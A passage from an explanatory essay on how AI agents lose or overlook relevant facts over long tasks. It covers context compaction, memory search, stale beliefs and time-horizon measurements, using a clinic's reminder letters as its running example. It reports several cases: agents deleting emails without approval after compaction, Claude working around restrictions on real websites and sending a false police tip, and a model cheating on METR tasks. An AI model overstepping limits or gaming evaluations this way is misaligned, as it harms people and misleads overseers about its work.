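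Salle and colleagues also found 269 instructions in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It omitted only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the instructions about what it must not do. The agent can likewise go on copying appointments without the sentence about the letters, so a summary may omit that sentence too.

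An agent can forget a rule without breaking it. In the program-building runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study was prompted by a February 2026 report from a director of AI alignment at Meta that an agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

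In one experiment, the user asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so some of the failures had another cause.

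Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. But most of the models were weaker than those in the coding sessions, and Wang and colleagues had usually inserted a single instruction into about 100,000 tokens of material on other subjects. The result shows how badly compaction can fail, but it is a poor estimate of how often the best current agents lose an instruction.

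*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the effect of shortening from that of omitting restrictions, using four kinds of task in which violations were common. No model broke its restrictions when the summary kept them, but the violation rate was 87% when the summary omitted them.

One remedy takes fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction to a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions, and models followed them 93 to 96% of the time in later questions. The method works because instructions are usually recognisable when the user gives them.

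This method would miss the sentence about the letters, because it is not an instruction and came from a document. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) proposes a broader scheme with five types of memory. The agent must keep every rule, may shorten factual beliefs within limits, and may discard records of past events. The sentence about the letters would probably count as a factual belief. It was not a reason against doing anything until the agent planned to switch off the old system.

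### Notes and similarity search

An agent can also write facts in a notes file that stays in the window, or store them outside it and search for them later. The usual search method compares meanings. An embedding model turns each note into a vector, and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the software turns the request into a vector too and fetches the notes with the closest vectors.

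Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, tested what happens when the relevant note doesn't resemble the request. In one case, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither text says so. There were 125 such cases, and in each one the fact came up in the middle of a long series of conversations. GPT-5-mini answered the questions under different conditions:

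| Condition | Correct when asked for the fact | Correct when the fact mattered indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the window | not tested | 84.0% |
| Best of six memory systems | 96.8% | 14.4% |
| Plain similarity search | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| Notes file always in the window | 98.4% | 68.8% |

The search systems still had the facts, because they could retrieve them when queried. The model could also have connected most of those facts with the request. It failed because the software chose which notes the model received, and could choose them only by their resemblance to the request.

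Searching repeatedly didn't help. One system that could search up to fifteen times scored no more than 7.2%. Li and colleagues explain this with the example of a user who has a cat and asks about lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The question "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" resembles no stored note. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" works, but the agent would think of it only if it already suspected the answer. This is the old objection that an index is useful only to someone who knows what to look up.

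Li and colleagues wanted cases in which resemblance would not help find the relevant fact, so they discarded the 700 of their 1,000 candidates in which the fact resembled the request too closely. The 16% is therefore a result for cases like the clinic's letters, not an estimate of how similarity search performs in everyday use.

The notes file did well, but on an easier task than the clinic's agent would face. It held up to 200 lines about one person, and the model updated it after every conversation. Four days of work at a clinic would produce many more facts to fit into limited space.

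Keeping facts permanently in view can also lead an agent to raise more false alarms, which Li and colleagues did not measure. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give reminders that nobody has asked for. For example, a user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi and later says, "I've arrived." In some versions the danger has already passed, and the model should stay silent. With the whole conversation available, GPT-4.1 gave the right reminder in 55% of the cases that needed one and correctly stayed silent in 77% of the cases where the danger had passed. When the agent also kept a few important facts permanently in view, it gave the right reminder in 65% of cases but correctly stayed silent in only 55%. The more capable GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, caught 98% of the straightforward dangers but stayed silent only 44% of the time when it should have.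 If the clinic's agent raised that many false alarms, the staff might soon stop reading its warnings.

An agent can also record when a note will matter. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores an intention together with the situation in which the agent should recall it. The system was better at offering timely help than ordinary memory systems, some of which made Claude Haiku 4.5 perform worse than it did with no memory. The clinic's agent might write on the first day, "Before the old system is shut off, find another way to send the letters."

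To write that note, the agent would have to foresee the switch-off and suspect that the old system printed the letters. That is reasonable to expect here, because its job was to replace the old system. For everything it read about, it could ask whether this would stop when the old system was gone. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which an agent writing a note predicts plausible later tasks and compares the consequences of leaving out different facts. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), describes a system that rehearses its memories for expected future situations as it stores them. Such forecasts help with foreseeable needs, but nobody studying how cedars grow would have predicted that the work would matter to astronomers.

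### A complete log: GrepMem

Storage is cheap, so an agent can remove text from its window without deleting it. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built a simple system on this principle, GrepMem, named after a standard program for searching text:

1. Software copies every message, action and result to a plain text file.
2. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from the original task and the summary.
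3. From then on, the agent can search the file for words or patterns. The search tool returns matching lines with a little of the surrounding text, ten matches at a time by default, or just counts the matches.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, to use the system. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training covered 4,000 tasks and scored only the model's final answers, so nobody had to label good summaries or searches. They also trained copies of the model to use other methods. All the models had a window of 32,768 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

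| Test | Summaries alone | Masking | Notes and searchable history | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench, exact values | 13.9 | 20.7 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| ContextBench, service logs | 6.6 | 6.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| BCP-Multi | 38.1 | 34.8 | 39.9 | 46.9 |
| AMA-Bench, record in a file | 45.5 | 44.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 |
| AMA-Bench, record read in parts | 45.2 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

ContextBench comes close to the worst case of the 1,000 independent facts. The agent reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and only then receives 24 questions about exact values, single entries or the number of entries of a given kind. A short summary can't contain all the possible answers. With GrepMem, the agent answered 95 to 97% of the questions correctly, while the two methods that discard information never exceeded 21%. Training was not the main reason for GrepMem's high scores, although some of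 the training tasks resembled this test, because the untrained model already scored 93.9% and 75.0% with GrepMem.

In BCP-Multi, the agent researches three questions at once in a collection of 100,000 documents, and its history is compacted about 25 times. Before training, the model scored 45.2% with summaries and 40.9% with GrepMem. After training, it scored 8.8 points higher with GrepMem than with summaries, but partly because training had lowered its score with summaries. The trained model with GrepMem scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained model with summaries.

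Other methods matched or beat GrepMem on some measures. The system with notes and a searchable history, modelled on MemGPT, scored slightly higher on exact values, though GrepMem used only 29% as many tokens on ContextBench overall. All four methods scored about the same on AMA-Bench, whose questions cover the recorded work of other agents. Many of those questions concern causes and changes that a good summary can preserve. When the model read the record in parts, GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries and scored less than one point higher.

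Salle and colleagues tried a similar idea with larger models. Before each compaction, their software saved the full history to a file and gave the agent the file's location. This didn't improve any model's results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Those agents could already reread the files they had written. A full log seems to help most when a task depends on exact details that exist nowhere else.

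Keyword search can also work better than searching by resemblance. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared the two on 116 questions about old conversations. When the results went straight into the context window, keyword search was more accurate with every combination of model and agent software, though the paper doesn't claim that this holds for other kinds of material. In *LMEB* (2026), an agent that searched by keyword beat an embedding method by 5 to 8 points on a measure of ranking quality. The agent used a much larger model, and it used an average of about 80,000 tokens on a simple question and 209,000 on one that required several facts.

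### Handing work to other agents

An agent can also give part of the job to a subagent, a second agent that starts with an empty context window. If ten subagents each take 50 of the 500 steps, each reads about 2.55 million tokens, for a total of about 25 million instead of 250 million. These figures don't include the instructions the subagents receive or the reports they write.

The main agent has to decide what to tell a subagent at the start of a task, and the subagent has to decide what to report at the end. Either may leave out something that later matters. If the clinic's main agent tells a subagent only to switch off the old system, the subagent never sees the sentence about the letters. If a subagent read the documents on the first day to find names and dates, its report probably left the letters out.

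There is less evidence about this method than about the others, and Salle and colleagues left a comparison with compaction to future work. One clear advantage of subagents, though, is that they can reread a large amount of old material with a new question without filling the main agent's context window.

### Finding the letters in time

A full log still contains the exact sentence about the letters on the third day. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes information that a memory no longer holds from information that it holds but does not supply when the agent needs it. A log prevents the first kind of loss but not the second, because the agent still needs a reason to search for "letters".

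The agent might well search for "old system", and a line such as "Reminder letters print overnight from the old system" would lead it to the letters. But the search would miss a line saying that the letters print from the computer in the back office.

A more dependable approach is to ask what depends on the old system before switching it off. The agent could do this in several ways:

- **Inspect the system.** Its scheduled jobs and print records might fill a few thousand tokens. They would reveal the printing even if no document mentioned it.
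- **Reread the whole history with this question.** Ten subagents could each read 100,000 tokens. That makes a million tokens, or 0.4% of the 250 million in the earlier example. If the agent did this at every step, it would again read about 250 million, so the method makes sense only before a few important actions.
- **Ask the staff.** This uses few tokens but takes up people's time, and the wording matters. *SafeCommit* (2026) points out that a general question such as "are you sure?" may not settle the fact in doubt. "Does anything still print from the old system?" is much more likely to.

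*SafeCommit* also suggests replacing a deletion with a step that the agent can reverse. The clinic could keep the old computer for a month after switching it off. However, staff would get no alert that the letters had stopped, and they might not find out until a patient missed an appointment.

Agents do not reliably check for such dependencies on their own. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as deleting a folder that still had one file in it. The results come from 27 agents that nearly always acted when the folder was empty. If the user said nothing about the contents, these agents went ahead in about two thirds of the runs, even when the search result listed the file. If the user added "It is empty", they went ahead in less than a third.

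Deleting a folder with a file in it isn't always a mistake, so not all of the two thirds are errors. The comparison between the two cases is more informative, because the file was equally visible in both, but the user's false statement gave the agents something to check the file against. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, usually checked the folder's contents when the record showed only a count, and they never acted on a false statement.

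The clinic could try to produce the same effect with a standing instruction telling the agent, before it switches off or deletes anything, to write down that nothing depends on it and then check whether that is true. The instruction would have to survive compaction, so it belongs on a separate list like the one Wang and colleagues used. The check would also be harder than it was for the folder, because a folder's record shows how many files it contains, while the old system has no entry for how many patients rely on it. To look in the print records, the agent must first think that an appointment system might print things. It has to get that idea from the model's general knowledge, because the request doesn't mention printing.

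## How does an agent know what its actions have changed, and when should it stop checking?

Suppose the clinic's agent never thinks of printing and switches off the old system on the third day. Its notes contain the line "Some patients get their reminders by letter", which was true that morning and is false by the next. The agent itself made the line false, but no error message appears and nothing in its context window changes. The agent is in the same position as the tea-making robot whose database still places the spoon in the cupboard.

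### Four ways to keep up

Under the law of inertia and the sleeping dog strategy, an agent assumes that an action changed only what it was meant to change, which is the way to keep its picture of the world current with the least work. A language model does this without a special rule, because old statements stay in its context window unchanged and keep affecting later steps even if they are no longer true.

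The agent can also reopen a file after editing it, which reveals other people's changes as well as its own. Each check takes an extra step and reveals only changes in the places the agent looks. For example, if the clinic's agent reopens the appointment list after the switch-off, it will find every appointment in place.

Tests make checking faster. A short program could compare all the appointments in the old and new systems in a second or two, and the agent could run it after every change. But a test checks only what its author chose to compare, so this one could still pass if the letters had stopped going out.

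Finally, the agent can predict the effects of an action before taking it. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a model suggest several actions and a simulator work out their likely consequences. The software then carries out one action and compares the observed result with the prediction before planning further. A mismatch could reveal an unforeseen effect. No working version exists yet, and the method depends on the effect showing up where the agent is looking, whereas at the clinic the first sign would be an empty printer tray the next morning.

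### State drift

State drift is a growing mismatch between an agent's record of the world and the world itself. Singh (2026), in *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, measured it in two small text-based worlds. In one, the agent had to collect, prepare and analyse data in a fixed order, and it was not reminded of every change at every step. In the other, it needed resources that could become unavailable through no action of its own, and it often could not see when this happened. Each world had a short list of true facts. At every step, Singh extracted the facts from the agent's running notes and calculated what share of the true ones were missing or recorded incorrectly.

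The agent's notes matched the world at first, but then a mismatch appeared and persisted. In Singh's graphs, it affects roughly a quarter to a half of the facts. The agent failed both tasks. Singh also tried a version that could keep more of its earlier notes, and its drift was indistinguishable from the original's.

This last result is not very surprising, because the drift came from changes the agent could not see, and a longer memory can't contain an observation the agent never made. Singh concludes that natural language is a poor medium for keeping track of the world, but the experiment didn't test an agent that used a different medium, and a database would have been just as wrong about an unseen change. The evidence is also thin, because Singh tested only one model, a version of Google's Gemma with two billion weights, for about 15 steps, and used the length of its reasoning to measure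 coherence. Because no run succeeded, the study can't show how much drift an agent can have and still succeed.

More context can also fail to help because the agent may overlook information it already has. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a case in which all the relevant conversations were in the prompt. The user had discussed a new 20-gallon fish tank at length and had also described a 5-gallon one. The user mentioned a 1-gallon tank, set up for a friend's child, only once, in the middle of a question about plants. When asked how many tanks there were, the agent answered two, although the question referred to the friend's tank.

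Agents also register a change but miss what follows from it. *MEME* tested whether six memory systems could work out how a changed fact affected other facts that depended on it. They succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, although they were adequate at retrieving facts that hadn't changed. Better prompts and most stronger models did not close this gap. Only an agent that kept its memory in files and ran Claude Opus 4.7 partly closed it. The clinic's agent needs this ability to infer that some patients will get no reminder because the old system is off.

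An outdated conclusion can cause errors even after the fact behind it has been corrected. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), researchers corrected a fact in an agent's memory but left in place a conclusion the agent had drawn from the old version. The agent then answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they removed the conclusion. When they replaced it with an unrelated sentence of the same length, accuracy was 99.1%, so the outdated content rather than the extra text caused the drop.

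Even when an agent has the new fact, it may not use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent acted on the current value in only 30 of the 55 test runs in which the memory system had supplied it. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark made an earlier belief out of date, often without mentioning that belief. The best model they tested was right 55.2% of the time. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old state of affairs.

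### When memory is worse than none

An agent with no memory of earlier jobs has to look everything up again, which is slow but keeps it from relying on outdated notes. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured how much this helps. In one example, an agent repays a friend for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the payment account linked to it and stores the account for next time. Before the next payment, the number passes to someone else. If the agent relies on the stored account, it skips the look-up and pays the wrong person.

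Ren and Zhang built 787 tasks in simulated apps for uses such as payments, messages and music, and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters attempted each task six times. In one condition, nothing changed. In the other, after the third attempt, they changed the facts that determined the right answer or action, without telling the agent. The table gives the success rate over the last three attempts for the 700 main tasks.

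| Agent | Nothing changed | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Reuses its earlier notes | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Checks its notes before reusing them | 80.7% | 70.6% |

Memory therefore helped by 11 points when the world was stable and hurt by about 50 when it had changed. On tasks that required an action, the agent that relied on its notes took an irreversible action on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, for example by sending money to the wrong account. The agent without memory did so once. Ren and Zhang note that an earlier benchmark, WK-Drift, had also shown that outdated memories of how to do a task can hurt performance, but its designers told the agent what had changed.

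These figures show how much harm blind trust can do, but not how often it does harm in practice. Every altered task changed exactly the fact that mattered, and an agent that repeats one task six times has a strong reason to reuse its answer.

The agent in the last row stores each answer with a few look-ups and the values they returned. For the dinner payment, one look-up is "which account belongs to this number?" Before reusing the answer, the software repeats the look-ups. If the values match, the agent keeps the answer; otherwise, it solves the task again. When Ren and Zhang changed only unrelated records, the method raised no false alarms in 3,271 checks.

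This is a practical way to keep a belief current without rereading everything, if somebody knows what the belief depends on. For a question about the most-played song, the software rechecked which songs were in the collection and the play counts of the top three. When Ren and Zhang moved lower-ranked items straight to the top in 18 such tasks, the check missed all 18 changes. Checking every item caught them all but needed about three times as many look-ups. In another version, the model wrote its own checks for 87 unfamiliar tasks. These caught 34 of 37 outdated notes and missed the other three because they left out a condition that mattered.

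An agent could instead rewrite its notes whenever it learns something, so that nothing old remains. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that condense their experience into general, reusable lessons, and found that small errors accumulate as each rewrite builds on the last. In one comparison, forbidding agents to rewrite old entries raised their score from 43.2 to 50.0, and hiding the old entries while they wrote new ones raised it to 70.0. General lessons go out of date more slowly than phone numbers, so the result doesn't show that an agent should keep an old phone number beside the new one.

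### Fridgeons

All these methods assume that most things stay the same, so the agent can leave most of its beliefs alone. In 1987 Fodor questioned whether most things do stay the same. He invented the property of being a "fridgeon", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every particle has while Fodor's fridge is running and none has while it is off. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, and by that count it changes more things than a bomb does.

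Fridgeons are easy to handle in logic, since one short formula covers them all, but they make the law of inertia hard to justify. People accept the law because they have noticed that most actions leave most properties unchanged, but this observation holds only for a suitable list of properties. Fodor asked what principle keeps fridgeons off the list. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about predictions. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.

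A language model learns which properties to use from people who write about colours, places, owners and prices. Hardly anyone outside philosophy writes about fridgeons. Words tend to survive because they refer to things that stay the same long enough to be worth mentioning. A model trained on those words probably inherits a set of properties for which the law of inertia mostly works, although nobody has stated the principle that selects them.

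The inheritance is imperfect, because ordinary language also has words that behave like "fridgeon". A woman can become a widow through an accident on the other side of the world. A file stops being the newest version when someone saves another, and a song stops being the most played when another has more plays. A note that uses such words can become false even though nobody has touched the thing it describes. The song changes that Ren and Zhang's check missed were of this kind.

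We can call a patient at the clinic "covered" if the clinic will remind them of their next appointment. Switching off the old system ends coverage for everyone who relies on the letters, without altering any patient records. Being covered has much the same form as being a fridgeon, since both depend on whether a machine somewhere is on. But ceasing to be a fridgeon has no further effect on a particle, whereas a patient who isn't covered may miss an operation.

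A suitable list therefore has to include any property that depends on a distant switch and has consequences somebody cares about, and finding those properties is the relevance problem again. Human language helps most with problems that many people have had and written about, and least with one office's private arrangements or software so new that nobody has described how it fails.

### When to stop thinking

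Even with a good list of properties, an action has more possible effects than anyone could check. Fodor compared the frame problem to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. The usual answer, from decision theory, is that a check is worth making if its expected benefit is greater than the time and effort it takes. For example, a check with a 2% chance of avoiding a 600-minute repair saves 12 minutes on average. If the check takes 2 minutes, it is worth making as long as the chance is above one in 300.

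The same rule shows when to stop checking. Suppose switching off the old system has a 4% chance of causing a certain problem, and each 2-minute check has a 50% chance of finding the problem if it is there. Each check that finds nothing makes it less likely that the problem exists, so the next check is worth less.

| Check | Chance that the problem exists | Chance that this check finds it | Expected saving |
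|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0% | 2.0% | 12.0 minutes |
| Second | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.1 minutes |
| Third | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.1 minutes |
| Fourth | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.6 minutes |

The agent should make three checks and stop, because the fourth costs more than it saves. (This assumes that the checks are independent. Running the same test four times would add nothing.)

Ren and Zhang use a related rule for stored answers, where the alternative to checking is to redo the work. Checking helps only if the stored answer turns out to be good, so a check must take less work than reusing the answer would save, multiplied by the chance that the answer is good. If redoing the work takes 30 minutes, reusing the answer takes 2 and the answer has an 80% chance of being good, the check must take less than 22.4 minutes. In their simulations, when an answer depended on a great many facts, checking them all took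 as much work as starting again.

The rule is easy to apply once the agent has a list of possible effects, but it can't produce that list. Before the switch-off, the agent might list lost appointments, staff who can't log in and a missing backup. It could estimate how likely and how harmful each one is and check them in the best order without a mistake, and the letters would still stop, because it never estimated a probability for an effect that wasn't on the list. Once someone thinks of the letters, the agent can use the rule to get the right answer in seconds.

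The agent could add a line for "something nobody has thought of". Suppose that one in twenty replacements of an office system breaks something unforeseen, and that each such break wastes 600 minutes. A search that was certain to find the problem would save 30 minutes on average. The agent can use this figure to decide roughly how long to look, but not where. It therefore has reason to prefer checks that don't require anyone to name the effect first, such as recording everything the old system sends out in an ordinary week, or switching it off for a trial day while the staff watch for trouble. The choice of trial still matters, because switching the system off for an afternoon would not reveal a problem with letters that print overnight.

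Agents also choose badly among the information they have. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, six short memories from earlier work at a company. One memory recorded that a discount had driven customers away and that nobody should use it again. In some runs, a later record had withdrawn that ban. Each model could look up the sources of two memories before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut.

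The models looked up the ban's source about one time in five. Where the ban no longer applied, their decisions followed it anyway in 116 of 150 cases. Nakayashiki then kept the number of look-ups at two but made sure that one of them was for the ban, and decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. So the models usually followed the new record once they saw it, and most of their earlier errors came from checking other things instead. When the memory described the discount without the ban, they looked up its source 67% of the time, which suggests that a firm rule makes the matter look settled.

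Nakayashiki largely fixed this with one sentence telling the models to prefer memories that state a limit on an option under consideration. The models then checked the ban and decided accordingly. Showing them the date of the latest record for each memory made no clear difference. The instruction worked because the crucial memory was a limit and the models had only six memories to choose from. But the same instruction would probably steer the clinic's agent away from "Some patients get their reminders by letter", which doesn't limit anything.

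An agent that checks on a fixed schedule doesn't have to decide when to check, but it wastes effort. In a further test by Ren and Zhang, one agent threw away every note after two rounds and solved the task afresh. While nothing relevant was changing, it made about seven calls to the model per task, compared with about one for an agent that rechecked its notes. After relevant changes, the agent on the fixed schedule was right 69.6% of the time and the one that rechecked its notes 89.1%. The fixed schedule had made the agent redo work while its notes were still good, and the agent still missed changes that happened between its scheduled updates.

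Models sometimes stop working too early and sometimes continue too long. Some gave up too early in Tran and Saparov's citation tests, while many open models ran out of room before answering in the cups task by Yen and colleagues. Ren and Zhang's agent without memory failed 653 of 2,100 attempts after the facts had changed. In 569 of those it ran out of its allowance before finishing, and in only 83 did it give a wrong answer. An allowance of 15 model calls is tight for some of these tasks, so not all of the 569 show poor judgement about when to stop. But they do show that each extra check uses up part of a limited allowance that the agent may need to finish its work.

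### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its model Claude had done on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. Fortune and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

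Most of these were probably not failures to see what mattered, as the letters were. According to Anthropic, Claude in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and an agent that works around an obstacle has usually registered it in some form. These cases more closely resemble the replies to the car-wash question that mentioned the need to bring the car and then recommended walking. The relevant fact was present but did not have the effect it should have. Training may be part of the cause. If it rewards finished tasks, a model can learn to treat a barrier as another problem to solve, and getting better at finding relevant facts would not correct that.

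The false tip is harder to classify. If Claude treated the site as part of an exercise, it missed the most important fact about a police form, that an officer may act on it, and the case is similar to that of the letters. If it had registered that the site was real and sent the tip anyway, the failure had another cause. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the task on a copy of the site, with and without a statement that real officers read the tips. If the statement stopped the agent, the likely cause would be a missing or neglected fact. If it made no difference, teaching the agent to check more would be unlikely to help.

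Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This works whatever the cause, because it limits what an action can change even if the agent doesn't foresee the change. It also protects against changes that people are slow to detect. Until someone noticed the tip, the people running the agent had outdated beliefs about what it had done, just as the clinic's staff would until the first patient didn't turn up.

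## Does success on long tasks show that the problem is solved?

Agents now finish jobs that would take a skilled person days. An agent that overlooks facts like the one about the letters should do badly at such jobs, because every extra hour of work gives it more to overlook. So either agents find what matters more reliably than their failures suggest, or long jobs depend less on this ability than one would expect.

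### How far agents get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) introduced the method, which times skilled people on software tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. For OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. By March 2026, it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR added longer tasks to its test in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

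Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks, and R&D World reports that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 if it discarded them and over 270 if it counted them as successes. The trend is more secure than any single figure, since ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that systematic errors in the human task times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

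Scores on freelance work have risen even faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model, which the company released in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

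OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures how its agents do on work that OpenAI's own researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so part of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

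### Length and reliability

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it succeeds with probability p^n.

| Chance that each step is right | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

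An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail almost two thirds of tasks with 100 steps. It might find every relevant fact and still fail because it copied a date wrongly, so failing a long task doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misjudged what was relevant.

Success is just as hard to interpret, because an agent can complete more long tasks without getting better at judging what matters. If tests catch nine in ten errors and the agent repairs them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

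The same assumptions imply that requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80%, which have followed similar trends, but not at 99%. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A clinic would presumably require more than 50% reliability before letting an agent switch off its appointment system.

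But real errors are not independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every attempt had an even chance of success, all six would succeed on only one task in 64.

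OpenAI's internal figures show the same pattern. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which suggests that the best models should succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. If errors were equally likely at every moment, an agent that succeeded on 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete about 3.5% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of roughly that length.

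An agent's success depends more on the particular task than on its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. People can list in advance most of what to watch for in a training run, such as whether the error is still falling or a machine has crashed. That may partly explain the difference, though code for serving models may also be harder to write.

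An agent fails certain tasks every time. The cause could be a skill the model lacks or an ambiguous instruction, but it could also be a fact that the agent never looks for. The clinic's agent would probably miss the letters on the second attempt for the same reason as on the first.

METR's definition of a long task includes part of the relevance problem. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To do this for a week, an agent has to use the right parts of its history at the right time. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one long task, and neither does searching ten million words for a few facts, because many people could share the work.

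But METR also makes its tasks self-contained, so that a newly hired person could do them. It notes that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. Freelance projects are similar, because the client writes a brief and chooses which files to attach. In both cases, someone has already separated the information that might matter from everything else in the organisation.

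### Tasks with a built-in check

One impressive long task of 2026 was the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In a program of that size, a change in one file can affect code almost anywhere else.

A translation has an unusual advantage, though, because the old program defines what the new one should do. A tester can give both the same input, and any difference in the output is probably an error. The agent doesn't have to foresee that a change will affect a distant file if a test fails as soon as that happens. The clinic's agent could check appointments this way by comparing them between the two systems, but nobody had written a similar check for the post.

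Automatic checks also help during training, because a program can reward a model for every correct answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Agents do worse on tasks whose results people have to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests of this kind. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task is closer than debugging to what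 Fodor had in mind, because a valid argument can still be weak in light of other things one knows. But philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is, so the result depends partly on whose scores METR used as the standard.

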